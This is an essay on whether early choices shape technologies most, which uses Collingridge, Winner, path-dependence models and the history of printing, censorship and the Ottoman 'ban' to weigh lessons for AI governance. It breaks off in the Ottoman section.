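# Early choices and lasting effects: how the printing press and the internet were steered, and what that suggests for AI

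## Why new technologies might be easiest to shape early

The early-choice claim is that people have the most freedom to decide how a technology will affect society while it is new, and less as it spreads. Its defenders usually cite the printing press and the internet, and they now argue that the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should be settled soon because settling them later will be much harder. A recent example is Leach (2026), *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which studies six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach justifies the interest in such early hearings with a 1980 passage by the political theorist Langdon Winner.

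Contingency is the degree to which an outcome could have been different had people chosen differently. Steering is a deliberate attempt by a government, company, church, standards body or inventor to direct a technology's effects on society. A technology's future can be highly contingent even when no one is able to steer it, so evidence of contingency does not by itself show that steering works.

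### Collingridge and Winner

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, he argued, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

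Studying a new technology more carefully at the start would not fully reveal its effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies keep changing, and that their effects appear only once people have built them into products, used them at scale and made them part of economic and social life.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose technologies that they could correct later, though people who cite him in favour of acting early tend to leave this out. He wanted them to keep several options alive and to prefer low fixed costs, many small units over a few huge ones, and systems in which mistakes show up quickly and cost little. He accepted that this means giving up some economies of scale. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and his cases included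 nuclear power and the US space shuttle. This advice aims to keep later changes affordable, rather than to get the choice right at the outset. He did not think late change was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling report that he wanted scrutiny of entrenched technologies to continue for as long as debate remained possible. They also find that he never explained how to identify the affected people in advance or how to give them real influence. This problem is greatest early on, when many of those people do not yet know that the technology concerns them.

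Winner (1980) made a bolder claim in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the essay that Leach quotes. He wrote that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a technique or system appears. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the choices, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes" once people have made the initial commitments. He compared new technologies to laws and the founding of states, which set a framework for generations.

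Winner's examples give more support to the claim that latitude is greatest when a technology is new than to the claim that it later vanishes. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s on. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use one, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. But Winner adds that engineers later fitted electronic sorters to the machine, which again changed the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. He distinguishes the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, and calls the later ones "equally critical in many instances". He also describes how disabled Americans in the 1970s drew attention to the buses, buildings and sidewalks that shut them out, and how designers were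 by then reworking many of these. Such changes, made to a technology or its rules after it is in wide use, are called retrofits, and Winner's examples show that they are possible even for something as settled as sidewalks.

### Momentum and constitutive choices

The historian Thomas Hughes described how the freedom shrinks. He studied electric power as a system that included banks, regulators, engineering schools and public opinion as well as generators and cables. He used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of such a system, once large, to keep moving in the same direction. Emerging systems are relatively flexible at first, according to FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* (2018). *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, gives some reasons why they become less flexible. An organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, and its staff stop exploring alternatives. The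 surroundings change too. Once Americans had taken up the private car, they built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport, which left fewer and fewer dense cities for buses and trolleys to serve.

The momentum metaphor is a good one because it doesn't imply that a technology's course is inevitable. A heavy moving body resists a push, but a big enough push still turns it. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, reports his conviction that technology is "quite tamable". Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, who study large technical systems, describe mature phases that come after momentum in Hughes's sequence.

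The sociologist Paul Starr (2004), in *The Creation of the Media*, looked at the same problem from the side of politics. Starr's term "constitutive choice" means a decision on law, ownership or network design that sets how a medium develops afterwards. Heim (2006), in a review of the book, sets out the three kinds that Starr distinguishes:

- legal and customary rules, on matters such as free expression, access to information, privacy and intellectual property;
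- the design of media and networks, and the organisation of the industries that run them;
- the institutions that create knowledge and skills, meaning education, research and innovation.

Starr compares countries, and his central finding, as Neem (2004) notes in *A Review of Paul Starr's The Creation of the Media*, is that Europeans and Americans used the same press, telegraph, telephone and radio in fundamentally different ways. This is better evidence of contingency than any single country's history, since an arrangement that worked abroad was at least possible there. It may not have been possible at home, because institutions and the distribution of power already differed between countries before anyone made these choices. Starr himself says that both come into play at such moments, which political scientists call critical junctures (short periods with unusually open options and long effects).

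Cheap postal rates for newspapers and magazines helped create a national public in the early United States, and Starr counts the Post Office among the constitutive choices. But according to Heim's review, the Post Office's creators did not appreciate what they were deciding, which Heim calls typical. This is awkward for people who hope to steer new technologies.

### Path dependence and the urn

Economists explain the lasting effects of early choices through path dependence, in which earlier steps change the odds or the cost of later ones. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the idea famous with the example of the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867, then spent six years rearranging the keys because the type bars jammed when struck in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its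 mechanics finished the QWERTY layout. The machine sold badly, and David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States in 1880. Rival designs without the jamming problem soon appeared, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer it as well.

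David's explanation centers on typists. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors adapted it to Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices then had a reason to buy the machine typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. David names three conditions behind this: keyboard and skill have to match, each new user lowers the cost of the system for the next one, and the investment in training is hard to undo. Manufacturers could switch keyboards more cheaply than trained typists could, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. The result was lock-in, a state in which leaving the current arrangement costs more than anyone able to change it will pay. Lock-in persists because of the installed base, which is the equipment, users, skills and contracts already committed to one version of a technology.

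David compares the process to a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, to show why the beginning matters so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If a share p of the n balls is red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability p. The expected number of red balls is then np + p out of n + 1, which is still a share of p. The best forecast of red's final share is its present share, so raising the share today raises the forecast of the final share by the same amount.

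Now let somebody add red balls by hand, once, before the drawing goes on.

| Urn before | Red balls added | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 5 | 50% → 86% | 50% → 98% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 5 | 50% → 52% | 50% → 69% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 250 | 50% → 86% | 50% → over 99% |

Adding the same five red balls moves the forecast by 36 points in the young urn and by about 2 in the older one, where matching the early result takes fifty times as many balls. This illustrates the argument for acting early, but people who use that argument mention the urn's other lessons less often. In the two-ball urn, the first random draw moves red's share to 67 or 33 percent, so luck has as much leverage as policy. Early interventions are also as easy to cancel as they are to make, since a rival can bring the urn back to even by adding five blue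 balls right after the five reds. The last column shows that a small push can still help in an old but closely balanced urn, if what matters is which colour ends up ahead.

The plain urn does not produce a single winner, because when it starts with one red ball and one blue ball, the shares settle down but every final share is equally likely. For one colour to take everything, the feedback has to be stronger, and David cites a theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and colleagues for that case. Arthur had already shown in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, small events may not average out, market shares can become locked in, and the result may be inefficient even though every buyer chose rationally.

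*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, explains Arthur's basic model with numbers. Some buyers prefer technology A, which is initially worth 10 to them, against 8 for technology B. Others have the opposite preference. Every ten purchases of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. At first, people buy the one they prefer. But once A leads by more than 20 purchases, even those who prefer B do better with A, and from then on everyone buys A. If both sorts of buyer are equally common and arrive at random, either technology takes roughly 400 purchases on average to gain such a lead. It can take many more or far fewer, so nobody can predict when the market will reach that point.

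In a variant, A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten people who buy it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten people who buy it. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after, because B stays at 4 until people buy it. After 90 purchases, A is worth 19 to the next buyer, but B would be worth 31 if those 90 people had bought it instead.

Applying these models to a real technology means accepting their assumptions. In the urn, balls never wear out, nobody looks ahead, and the colours differ only in number. Where each new user makes a technology more expensive or worse for the next, the effects of early accidents fade, and ordinary supply and demand can explain the outcome without history. If equipment wears out within a few years and users need no special training, earlier adoptions lose much of their influence. An adapter that lets rival technologies work together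 removes most of the reason to follow the majority. A government can also sometimes decree the adoptions that the 250 added balls represent, and may think the result well worth the expense.

### The quarrel over the keyboard

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's story in 1990 and the theory behind it in 1995. David had cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which switching to a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for gains that large was dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the Dvorak layout's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. If the advantage is that small, people stay with QWERTY because switching isn't worth the trouble, and its survival doesn't show that they missed out on anything better.

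Liebowitz and Margolis argued on theoretical grounds that when a better outcome is visible and attainable, somebody can make money by bringing it about. In Arthur's variant, for example, whoever owned technology B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and raise the price later. Liebowitz and Margolis reserved the term "third-degree path dependence" for a loss that people could have remedied and didn't, and said that nobody had demonstrated a single case.

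Puffert, who has written in defence of path dependence, answers that people lack foresight about a new product in an untested market, so lock-in can happen before anyone knows which option will be most profitable. He adds that even when no option is better overall, some people gain from the outcome and others lose. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the typing schools, which were central to David's explanation of how the QWERTY keyboard became standard. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on their own keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, supports the critics with a different argument, that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems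 of their users.

The objection is right about persistence. An arrangement's survival doesn't show that an early choice trapped us in it, though popular versions of the early-choice claim often assume it does. But the claim requires only that a different outcome was possible, not that a better one was. Dvorak's keyboard is the wrong comparison for testing this, because it appeared more than thirty years after the industry had settled. The Ideal keyboard was on sale at the right time, and timings of Dvorak typists don't measure the Ideal's chances. Kay's finding is relevant to those chances, because the better QWERTY suited its first users, the less its victory looks like an accident.

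### The determinist alternative

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's social effects follow mainly from the technology itself, regardless of what people decide about it. Few historians of technology now accept it as a general theory, and in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) treats it as an error the field has outgrown. But the view has more merit than its reputation suggests. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, even Jedlička (2026), a critic, credits determinists with drawing attention to hard physical limits on what can happen.

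The good version of the argument is that some technologies only work under a particular kind of organization. Winner, though no determinist, sets it out at length. An atom bomb is so lethal that any state that owns one, democratic or not, needs a rigid, closed chain of command over it. The business historian Alfred Chandler made a similar case about railways. He argued that running trains safely and regularly over long distances required a hierarchy of salaried managers, and that small family firms usually couldn't do the job. If this is right, the only real decision is whether to have the technology at all, and competition may leave little choice about that. A determinist would also say that arrangements last because they suit the technology, and that people would have arrived at them sooner or later from any starting point.

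So a long-lived arrangement supports both views equally, and only cases where people organised the same technology differently can help us decide between them. Hughes describes one of the best such cases. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. Hughes found that the cause was legislation, not British engineering. From 1882 onwards, Parliament had passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, so that those authorities could regulate it or buy it.

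A determinist can rightly reply that London's fragmented system had high costs, and that Londoners used little electricity compared with Americans and Germans. Politics greatly changed the outcome, but it could not make a fragmented system as cheap as a unified one. I think it makes most sense to ask how much politics can shape each feature of a technology, since people could plainly choose the frequency of the current but not the advantages of scale. Hughes reached a similar view. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of a book of essays on the subject, he meant momentum as a middle position between determinism and the doctrine that society shapes technology.

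### What has to be true

The early-choice claim combines three assertions: that real alternatives exist early, that change gets harder with time, and that early actors can tell which choices matter. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true. Determinists deny the first. Hughes, David and Arthur support the second, with exceptions for retrofits and for the conditions under which the urn model is misleading. The third has the least support, and Collingridge's dilemma comes close to contradicting it. A historian can explain why two countries ended up with different newspapers without assuming this foresight, but someone urging a legislature to act this year has to assume it, because acting early on the wrong thing uses up the effort and may lock in the mistake.

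To test the claim on a particular case one needs answers to four questions.

1. Was there a live alternative? Somebody at the time should have built it, proposed it or adopted it elsewhere, with some prospect of success. An option that occurs only to later historians doesn't count.
2. When did people make the choice? It may turn out that there were several, years apart, and that the famous one was not the one that decided things.
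3. How long did the result last? After Liebowitz and Margolis, the answer has to come with a reason, since people also keep arrangements because they go on liking them.
4. What did reversal cost? Where nobody tried, the cost is an estimate, and lack of interest can look very much like lock-in.

"Early" can be measured in years, in adoption (how many of the possible users have taken the technology up) or in installed base (the equipment and skills already committed to it), and unless the measure is chosen beforehand, almost any decision that turned out to matter can be called early. The three measures can differ widely. A free service that millions of people tried last month has high adoption but hardly any installed base, since they can all leave tomorrow. In 1880 QWERTY was already seven years past the Remington contract and thirteen past Sholes's patent application, but there were only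 some 5,000 typewriters and no touch typists. The outcome was still open then, but no longer was fifteen years later. The internet is harder to place. Princeton CITP's blog post *The Creation of the Media* (2004) drew from Starr's book the lesson that "the choices we make now" would shape the internet for a very long time, yet hundreds of millions of people were already online.

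## Printing in Germany, Italy and France: free entry first, censorship later

Printing is the oldest technology that defenders of the early-choice claim cite, and one of the easiest to test the claim on. A century after the invention of the press, printers worked in about 150 European cities under many different rulers, so historians can compare how the same technology developed under different laws and markets.

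Johannes Gutenberg and his partners set up Europe's first movable-type printing business in Mainz around 1447. A scribe had to write out every copy of a book, but a printer could set the type once and print as many copies as people would buy. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives the example of the Ripoli press in Italy, which in 1483 spent 3 florins on typesetting for every 20 pages of Plato's dialogues and printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged 1 florin for each copy of 20 pages. Leaving aside paper and the labour of printing, the press was cheaper from the fourth copy on.

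Book prices kept falling for more than a hundred years. In a summary of their work for LSE's business blog, the two economists put the fall at 2.4 percent a year, or 1.7 percent after allowing for changes in content and format. At the lower rate, a book that cost 100 at the start would cost about 18 a century later.

Printers from Mainz took the craft abroad. One of them, Johannes of Speyer, opened the first press in Venice in 1469, and by 1500 Europe had more than 1,000 printing shops, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The printing press*. *A time to print, a time to reform*, a study of late medieval technology, reports that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, because running and repairing clocks and presses took similar mechanical skills.

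### Why almost anyone with money could print

Guilds controlled most urban crafts, but printing was new and fell outside their rules. Anyone who could raise the money for a press and find authors could go into business, as Dittmar explains in CORDIS's *Printing money*, an account of the research for the European Commission. Governments mostly left printers alone. Venice intervened mainly by granting privileges, temporary monopolies on single books, and a law of 1517 limited these to new works.

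Political fragmentation also helped keep the trade open in Germany. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, was a federation of semi-autonomous principalities and cities, so no single ruler could close the trade. Dittmar and Seabold find that 8 percent of printers moved permanently from one city to another.

Open entry to printing came from a gap in guild law and from borders that had nothing to do with books. It shaped the medium for decades, but Starr's term "constitutive choice" fits it badly because no prince, bishop or anyone else chose it as a policy.

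The trade could have been more closed, as it was in Spain. In 1502 Ferdinand and Isabella began to require a permit for printing or importing books, and they put bishops and archbishops in charge of issuing it (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, *Freedom of the Press?*, 2021). English governments later relied on licensing too. Printers' societies with restricted membership came late to Italy and Germany. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, dates the one in Venice to 1567 and the one in Leipzig to 1595. Membership in Venice became compulsory only in 1653.

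Even with open entry, most printing cities had only a few firms. In the mid-1500s a full set of equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, paper was expensive, and printers recovered their money slowly. About 40 percent of printing cities had a single firm, and only a little over 20 percent had five or more. These shares hardly changed between 1500 and 1575, although the number of cities with active printers rose from 83 to 188.

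Printers in other cities offered little competition, because books were heavy to transport and easily damaged. The Venetian publisher Benedetto Giunti complained in a letter of 1550 that, with winter coming, books on the road or at sea might get wet. Reprinting a text in the city where people wanted it was usually easier than shipping copies there.

Even in cities with several firms, printers often colluded. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate with some smaller ones. Together the two had produced a third of the city's publications in the 1470s. Both died within a year, and the syndicate fell apart. Competition among a city's printers could therefore depend on chance events such as deaths, and Dittmar and Seabold built their study around such events.

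### Presses and the Reformation

In October 1517 Martin Luther, who taught in the small town of Wittenberg, circulated 95 theses against corruption in the Catholic Church. Printers in several German cities published them within months. The Protestant Reformation that followed ended the Church's monopoly on religion in western Europe, and historians broadly agree that print was central to the Reformation's spread. Becker and colleagues mention an older argument that the followers of Jan Hus, an earlier Bohemian reformer, failed partly because they had no printing press to spread their ideas.

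The first statistical studies compared cities that had an early press with cities that did not. In the 2014 published version of *Printing and Protestants* (2011), Rubin found that cities that already had a press in 1500 were significantly more likely than others to turn Protestant. According to Becker and colleagues, Dittmar found in 2011 that cities with a press in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar cities.

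Presses did not spread to towns at random, which is a problem for both comparisons. A town with many skilled mechanics might have grown quickly, and its people might have listened to Luther, even without a printer. Both studies use statistical methods to deal with this, and *A time to print, a time to reform* still finds an effect of the press on the Reformation after accounting for which towns had clocks.

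In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) examined how many printers a city had, not only whether it had any. Their data cover all known publications from 1454 to 1600, more than 295,000 from over 200 cities. The detailed estimates are in the 2017 draft, and some may have changed before publication.

They measured religious content from book titles, which in the sixteenth century were long enough to describe a book's argument. They fitted a statistical model to book titles by 459 authors whose allegiance historians know, then used it to classify everyone else who wrote on religion. The model correctly classified 86 percent of the authors whose allegiance was known.

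There is a good commercial reason to expect that the number of printers in a city mattered. City councils, which at first opposed the reformers, usually gave their official printing to one firm. A city's only printer risked losing that work by publishing Luther, and might even provoke the council into inviting a rival. Where there were several firms, most had no council contract to lose, and Luther's works sold well.

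Printers' religious convictions had little to do with what they printed. Johann Schott published a successful book by Luther in 1520 and printed the pope's condemnation of Luther a few weeks later. In Strasbourg, all five major firms produced Protestant works, including the one run by a committed Catholic.

Data from 191 German-speaking cities fit this account. Cities with at least two printing firms in the decade before Luther's theses produced roughly 240 to 265 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554 than cities with one. Only the higher figure, which compares cities in the same region, is statistically significant. The difference in Catholic publications was close to zero.

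But lively, argumentative towns may attract both printers and religious reformers. To get around this, Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as an instrument, meaning an event that changes the number of printers for reasons unconnected with a city's appetite for reform. When a master printer died, the heirs struggled to keep up production, business partners went to court over unsold stock, and agreements between firms lapsed. Newcomers then moved in. Each death between 1508 and 1517 was associated with about one more firm in the city, after allowing for the number of firms in the previous decade.

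| Extra publications, 1518–1554, for each additional firm before the Reformation | Protestant | Catholic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison of cities | 35 | 17 (not statistically significant) |
| Using printers' deaths | 134 | 56 |

The second row gives weaker support to the idea that competition favoured Protestant ideas in particular. When the estimate relies on deaths, Catholic output also rises significantly, and Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they cannot consistently rule out equal effects on Protestant and Catholic output. It is safer to conclude that competition produced more religious printing of every kind. This still helped the reformers more than the Church, because the Church already had pulpits in every town and the reformers at first had few.

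Another weakness of the instrument is that cities with more printers tend to have more printer deaths. The study controls for the number of firms in each city in 1498–1507, but a city whose book trade grew after that would have both more deaths and more firms, even if the deaths had no effect on the number of firms. A death could also raise the count without adding competition if the printer who died and the newcomer who replaced them are both counted as active during the decade. There is good historical evidence that deaths broke up cartels, so the mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

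### From pamphlets to laws

From 1521 on, reformers worked with city councils to pass laws that reorganised worship, set up public schools and extended welfare. Dittmar and Seabold find that a city with one standard deviation more printed Protestant output in 1518–1521 was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to have such a law by 1554.

The evidence that this link is causal is weaker. Economists usually want an instrument's F-statistic, a standard measure of its strength, to be above 10. Here it is 17 when the analysis controls for few other facts about each city, 4.5 when it controls for many, and 2.6 when it compares only cities in the same region. In that last comparison, the effect on laws is no longer statistically significant. So there is better evidence that competition changed what printers printed than that it changed the law.

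The religious map of Germany then lasted for centuries, mainly because of a treaty rather than printing. War between the emperor and the Protestant princes in 1546–47 stopped the spread of the new laws, and in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most rulers decide the religion of their own territory. The treaty would have kept the map in place whether pamphlets or sermons had converted the cities.

The timing doesn't fit the early-choice claim well. The printers' deaths that Dittmar and Seabold study happened sixty to seventy years after Gutenberg opened the workshop in Mainz, when printing was no longer new. The new element in 1517 was Luther's message. The number of printers in a city mattered so much in that decade because a religious crisis broke out, which suggests that the critical juncture was in the Church's history more than in the history of printing. Open entry was an early condition,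 and without it fewer rivals could have entered when a printer died. But a city with one printer in 1490 could still have had three by 1517.

Luther also chose to write in German to reach people who knew no Latin. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) finds a sharp rise in vernacular religious printing immediately after 1517. The rise was strongest in Protestant cities but also occurred in Catholic ones, and non-religious books showed a similar pattern. Luther's success changed printers' habits some seventy years after the press appeared, though they had been free to publish in German for decades.

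### Merchants' manuals

Dittmar and Seabold looked for economic effects in manuals for merchants. Italian merchants had worked out double-entry bookkeeping, commercial arithmetic and ways of paying without cash by the 1300s, but these methods spread slowly until printers began to sell manuals. A catalogue lists 1,151 of them between 1474 and 1600. Merchants' own records also show the change. For example, the Antwerp cloth merchant Frans de Pape switched from Roman to Arabic numerals in the 1560s.

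Across 239 European cities, the ones that printed more manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600. When the calculation includes manuals, a city's total book output has no clear relationship with its growth. This corrects the finding that presses made cities grow, because it implies that the effect depended on what people printed.

Growth could also lead to more manuals, since growing cities have more merchants to buy them. To account for this, Dittmar and Seabold again used deaths, this time of printers who had published manuals. They estimate that each extra manual made a city's population 0.7 to 2.5 percent larger by 1600. The average city grew by 30 percent over the century. Deaths of other printers had almost no effect on growth, so the result is less likely to reflect only a general boom in printing.

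A related estimate is harder to believe. Each additional manual in the decade when a generation turned 20 was associated with 0.4 to 0.8 more people from that generation in the standard dictionary of German biography, counting only careers outside the Church and the nobility. The average was 0.4, so if the manual were the cause, it would have at least doubled the number of notable people from a typical city. Part of the association may come from other things that arrived with a specialised printer.

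In Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism*, Starr objected that Dittmar and Seabold's whole approach missed the political and cultural context, including differences in censorship, the guilds' control over work, intellectual property and literacy. Comparing cities within the same region partly answers this, because neighbouring towns often had similar customs and rulers. The rest of the objection adds to their finding more than it undermines it, since a printer's death could bring in a competitor only because no guild or licensing office blocked new printers.

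### Early bans and weak enforcement

The popes saw printing as a danger early on, and German bishops asked them to act. In 1479 Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Innocent VIII issued the first general papal rules on printing in 1487, and in 1501 Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors to stop the printing of forbidden books in Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg.

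The popes had no way to make printers obey these orders. If control is easiest while a technology is young, the orders should have had the best chance of working, because the first came only 32 years after the Mainz workshop opened. The popes also didn't face Collingridge's problem of not knowing what to worry about, because they feared heresy and print did go on to spread it. Becker and colleagues describe a patchwork in which states, universities, bishops and even guilds all tried to censor under unclear laws, condemning single works and authors without any general list.

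Cologne may be a partial exception. All three papal orders concerned the city, and Dittmar names it as a place where a few publishers dominated and control of ideas was tighter. Nobody has separated the effect of the orders from that of having so few publishers.

The next attempt to restrict printing came in 1521, when Emperor Charles V issued the Edict of Worms, which banned people from reading or owning Luther's works. Local authorities decided what this meant in practice. Nuremberg's council pressed its printers that year not to publish Lutheran tracts, then gave in to popular pressure and adopted the Reformation. In Leipzig, where Lutheran publishing had flourished, the duke imposed restrictions that lasted until his death years later. Across the Empire's Protestant cities, authors whom the Church later banned accounted for around 60 percent of all books printed, and their share stayed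 near that level until about 1550.

### The lists of forbidden books

The University of Paris drew up the first formal index, or list of forbidden books, in 1544. Its theologians had revised it five times by 1556, when it contained more than 500 condemnations. The universities and inquisitions of other Catholic countries soon produced their own.

Becker and colleagues tested whether these lists worked. They matched banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed up to 1650, then compared how often printers published banned and permitted authors in the three decades before and after each index. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between authors and between cities. After the Paris index, the number of books by banned authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to the number by permitted authors.

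The theologians probably listed authors who were selling well, and some of those would have gone out of fashion anyway, which would make the bans look more effective than they were. Becker and colleagues partly allow for this by accounting for when an author first appeared in print. They also treat every listed author as wholly banned, although the censors had condemned the complete works of only about two-thirds of them. This should lead them to underestimate the bans' effect.

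An index had much less effect outside the country or territory that issued it, even in nearby towns. Older histories report that the Paris bans drove business to printers in Lyon and other provincial cities, where the Paris theologians could not enforce them. So the fall was real, but some of the books were printed elsewhere instead.

Becker and colleagues also find that cities where forbidden material made up a larger share of printing grew faster and attracted more famous people. This is weaker evidence about censorship, because a city where printers could defy the Church probably differed from an obedient one in other ways that helped it grow.

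### Venice changes sides

Venice was one of the largest printing centres in Europe, and for almost eighty years its printers met hardly any censorship. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, explain that the republic could ignore the pope because it was on good terms with England and the league of German Protestant princes. In 1547 Henry VIII of England died and Charles V defeated the princes. This left Venice isolated as the Ottoman threat to its trade was growing, so it needed good relations with the pope and the emperor. That spring the government set up a new heresy court of three churchmen and three Venetian nobles.

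At first the court achieved little against the book trade in general. The publishers fought its index of 1549, which the government never enforced, and another was withdrawn in 1554. (Jewish printers fared much worse. Their large industry disappeared from Venice for at least a decade after the Roman inquisition ordered the burning of the Talmud in 1553.) In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman index, which condemned about 1,000 writings, and pressed Venice to enforce it. This time the government complied, and its officials searched the customs house, shops and storerooms, fined the owners of banned books and burned the stock.

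Comino and colleagues studied 27 family firms that published in Venice throughout this period, focusing on 1537 to 1587. They counted how many of the books each firm printed before 1547 later appeared on an index, and classed 18 firms as exposed to the censorship and 9 as not exposed. The firms could not have chosen their earlier books to avoid the bans, because nobody in 1540 could know what the censors would ban twenty years later.

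The two groups followed similar trends until 1559. After that, the exposed firms published 6.7 fewer new editions a year than if the earlier gap between the groups had continued, a relative fall of 51 percent. No such effect appears from 1547 to 1558, when Venice had a heresy court but no enforced index.

A relative fall can reflect rivals' growth as well as the losers' decline, so Comino and colleagues compared both groups with 20 German and Swiss firms that were largely beyond the inquisition's reach. About half of the gap was a real decline in the exposed firms' output, and the other half was growth among competitors who took over the business. Censorship therefore reduced total output by far less than the relative fall suggests, but it changed which firms led the industry. In 1537–46 the three largest publishers in the sample were all exposed firms, and by 1578–87 none of the three largest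 was.

Publishing of literature in Italian also fell sharply, and the exposed firms became more reluctant to take on living authors, even ones whom no index mentioned. The later index of 1564 encouraged this caution by banning obscene books without defining obscenity and by letting censors suspend a book for months or years while they decided which passages to cut.

The evidence has some gaps. The comparison group has only nine firms. Books that later appeared on an index made up 3 percent of the exposed firms' earlier output, a small share for an effect this large. Firms with a higher share also did not lose more than firms with a moderate one. Comino and colleagues answer that punishments were not proportionate to the number of banned titles, since a publisher could face arrest or excommunication over a single one. That is reasonable, but without larger losses at firms with higher shares,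 it remains possible that the two groups differed in some other way that began to matter around 1559.

Even with that doubt, the Venetian case counts against the idea that control has to come early. The government started controlling the press ninety years after the first one opened in the city, when the industry had rich firms and an international market, and it still changed what those firms published. How long printing had existed mattered less than whether the government wanted to enforce the rules. Venetian publishers had been strong enough to defeat the index of 1549. They were no weaker ten years later, but the republic now had more to gain from pleasing the pope.

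Printing's early spread did matter in Germany. Comino and colleagues cite historians who think that the Roman indexes failed there because Protestant texts and German Bibles were already too common to remove. But it was not the only factor, because Catholic and Protestant cities in the Empire had equally old presses and still diverged. In Catholic cities, the share of books by banned authors dropped steeply after about 1550, while Protestant cities went on printing them in large numbers and showed only a slow decline towards the end of the century.

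Venice's controls lasted for decades but were not permanent. In 1585 the gap between the two groups of firms was close to ten editions a year and still widening. When Rome issued a longer index in 1596, Venetian printers protested against the powers it gave to local clergy, and their government took their side and negotiated an agreement with the pope. The Church's influence on the Venetian press faded during the seventeenth century. Banned books began to circulate again, and Venetian printers eventually began publishing them.

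## Why the Ottoman Empire printed late

The popes' early orders against heretical printing failed because nobody enforced them, but the Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that stopped the press in time. In the standard account, Sultan Bayezid II issued an edict in 1485 that made printing punishable by death, and his son Selim I renewed it in 1515. Muslims in the empire printed nothing in their own languages until 1727, when a later sultan permitted a press in Istanbul. If the account is true, it strongly supports the early-choice claim, because a decision made less than forty years after Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz kept the press out for more than two centuries.

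People still tell the story as fact. You On AI's *The Ottoman Printing Ban*, an entry in an online guide, calls the ban "the canonical historical case of innovation resistance". History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* includes the same decree but dates it to 1484.

### The search for the edicts

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz reported that she could find only two sultans' decrees on printing and that neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people were breaking open their shipments and taking the goods. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted the Istanbul press.

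The earliest source Kathryn Schwartz found for the ban is a 1584 book by André Thevet, a French priest and cosmographer, who offered no evidence for it. Schwartz's teacher, the historian Ann Blair, calls Thevet "colorful and unreliable". In a tribute to Schwartz, Blair (2023) notes that he knew no Arabic and that the real author of one of his travel books sued him for taking the credit.

Thevet's ban also differs from the one modern historians usually describe. He wrote that a ban in 1483 forbade Turks to use printed books at all, yet Bayezid accepted a printed geography book from a Florentine merchant that same year, as Leber points out in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*. Modern historians usually describe a ban on printing in Arabic script, which is easier to reconcile with the known facts.

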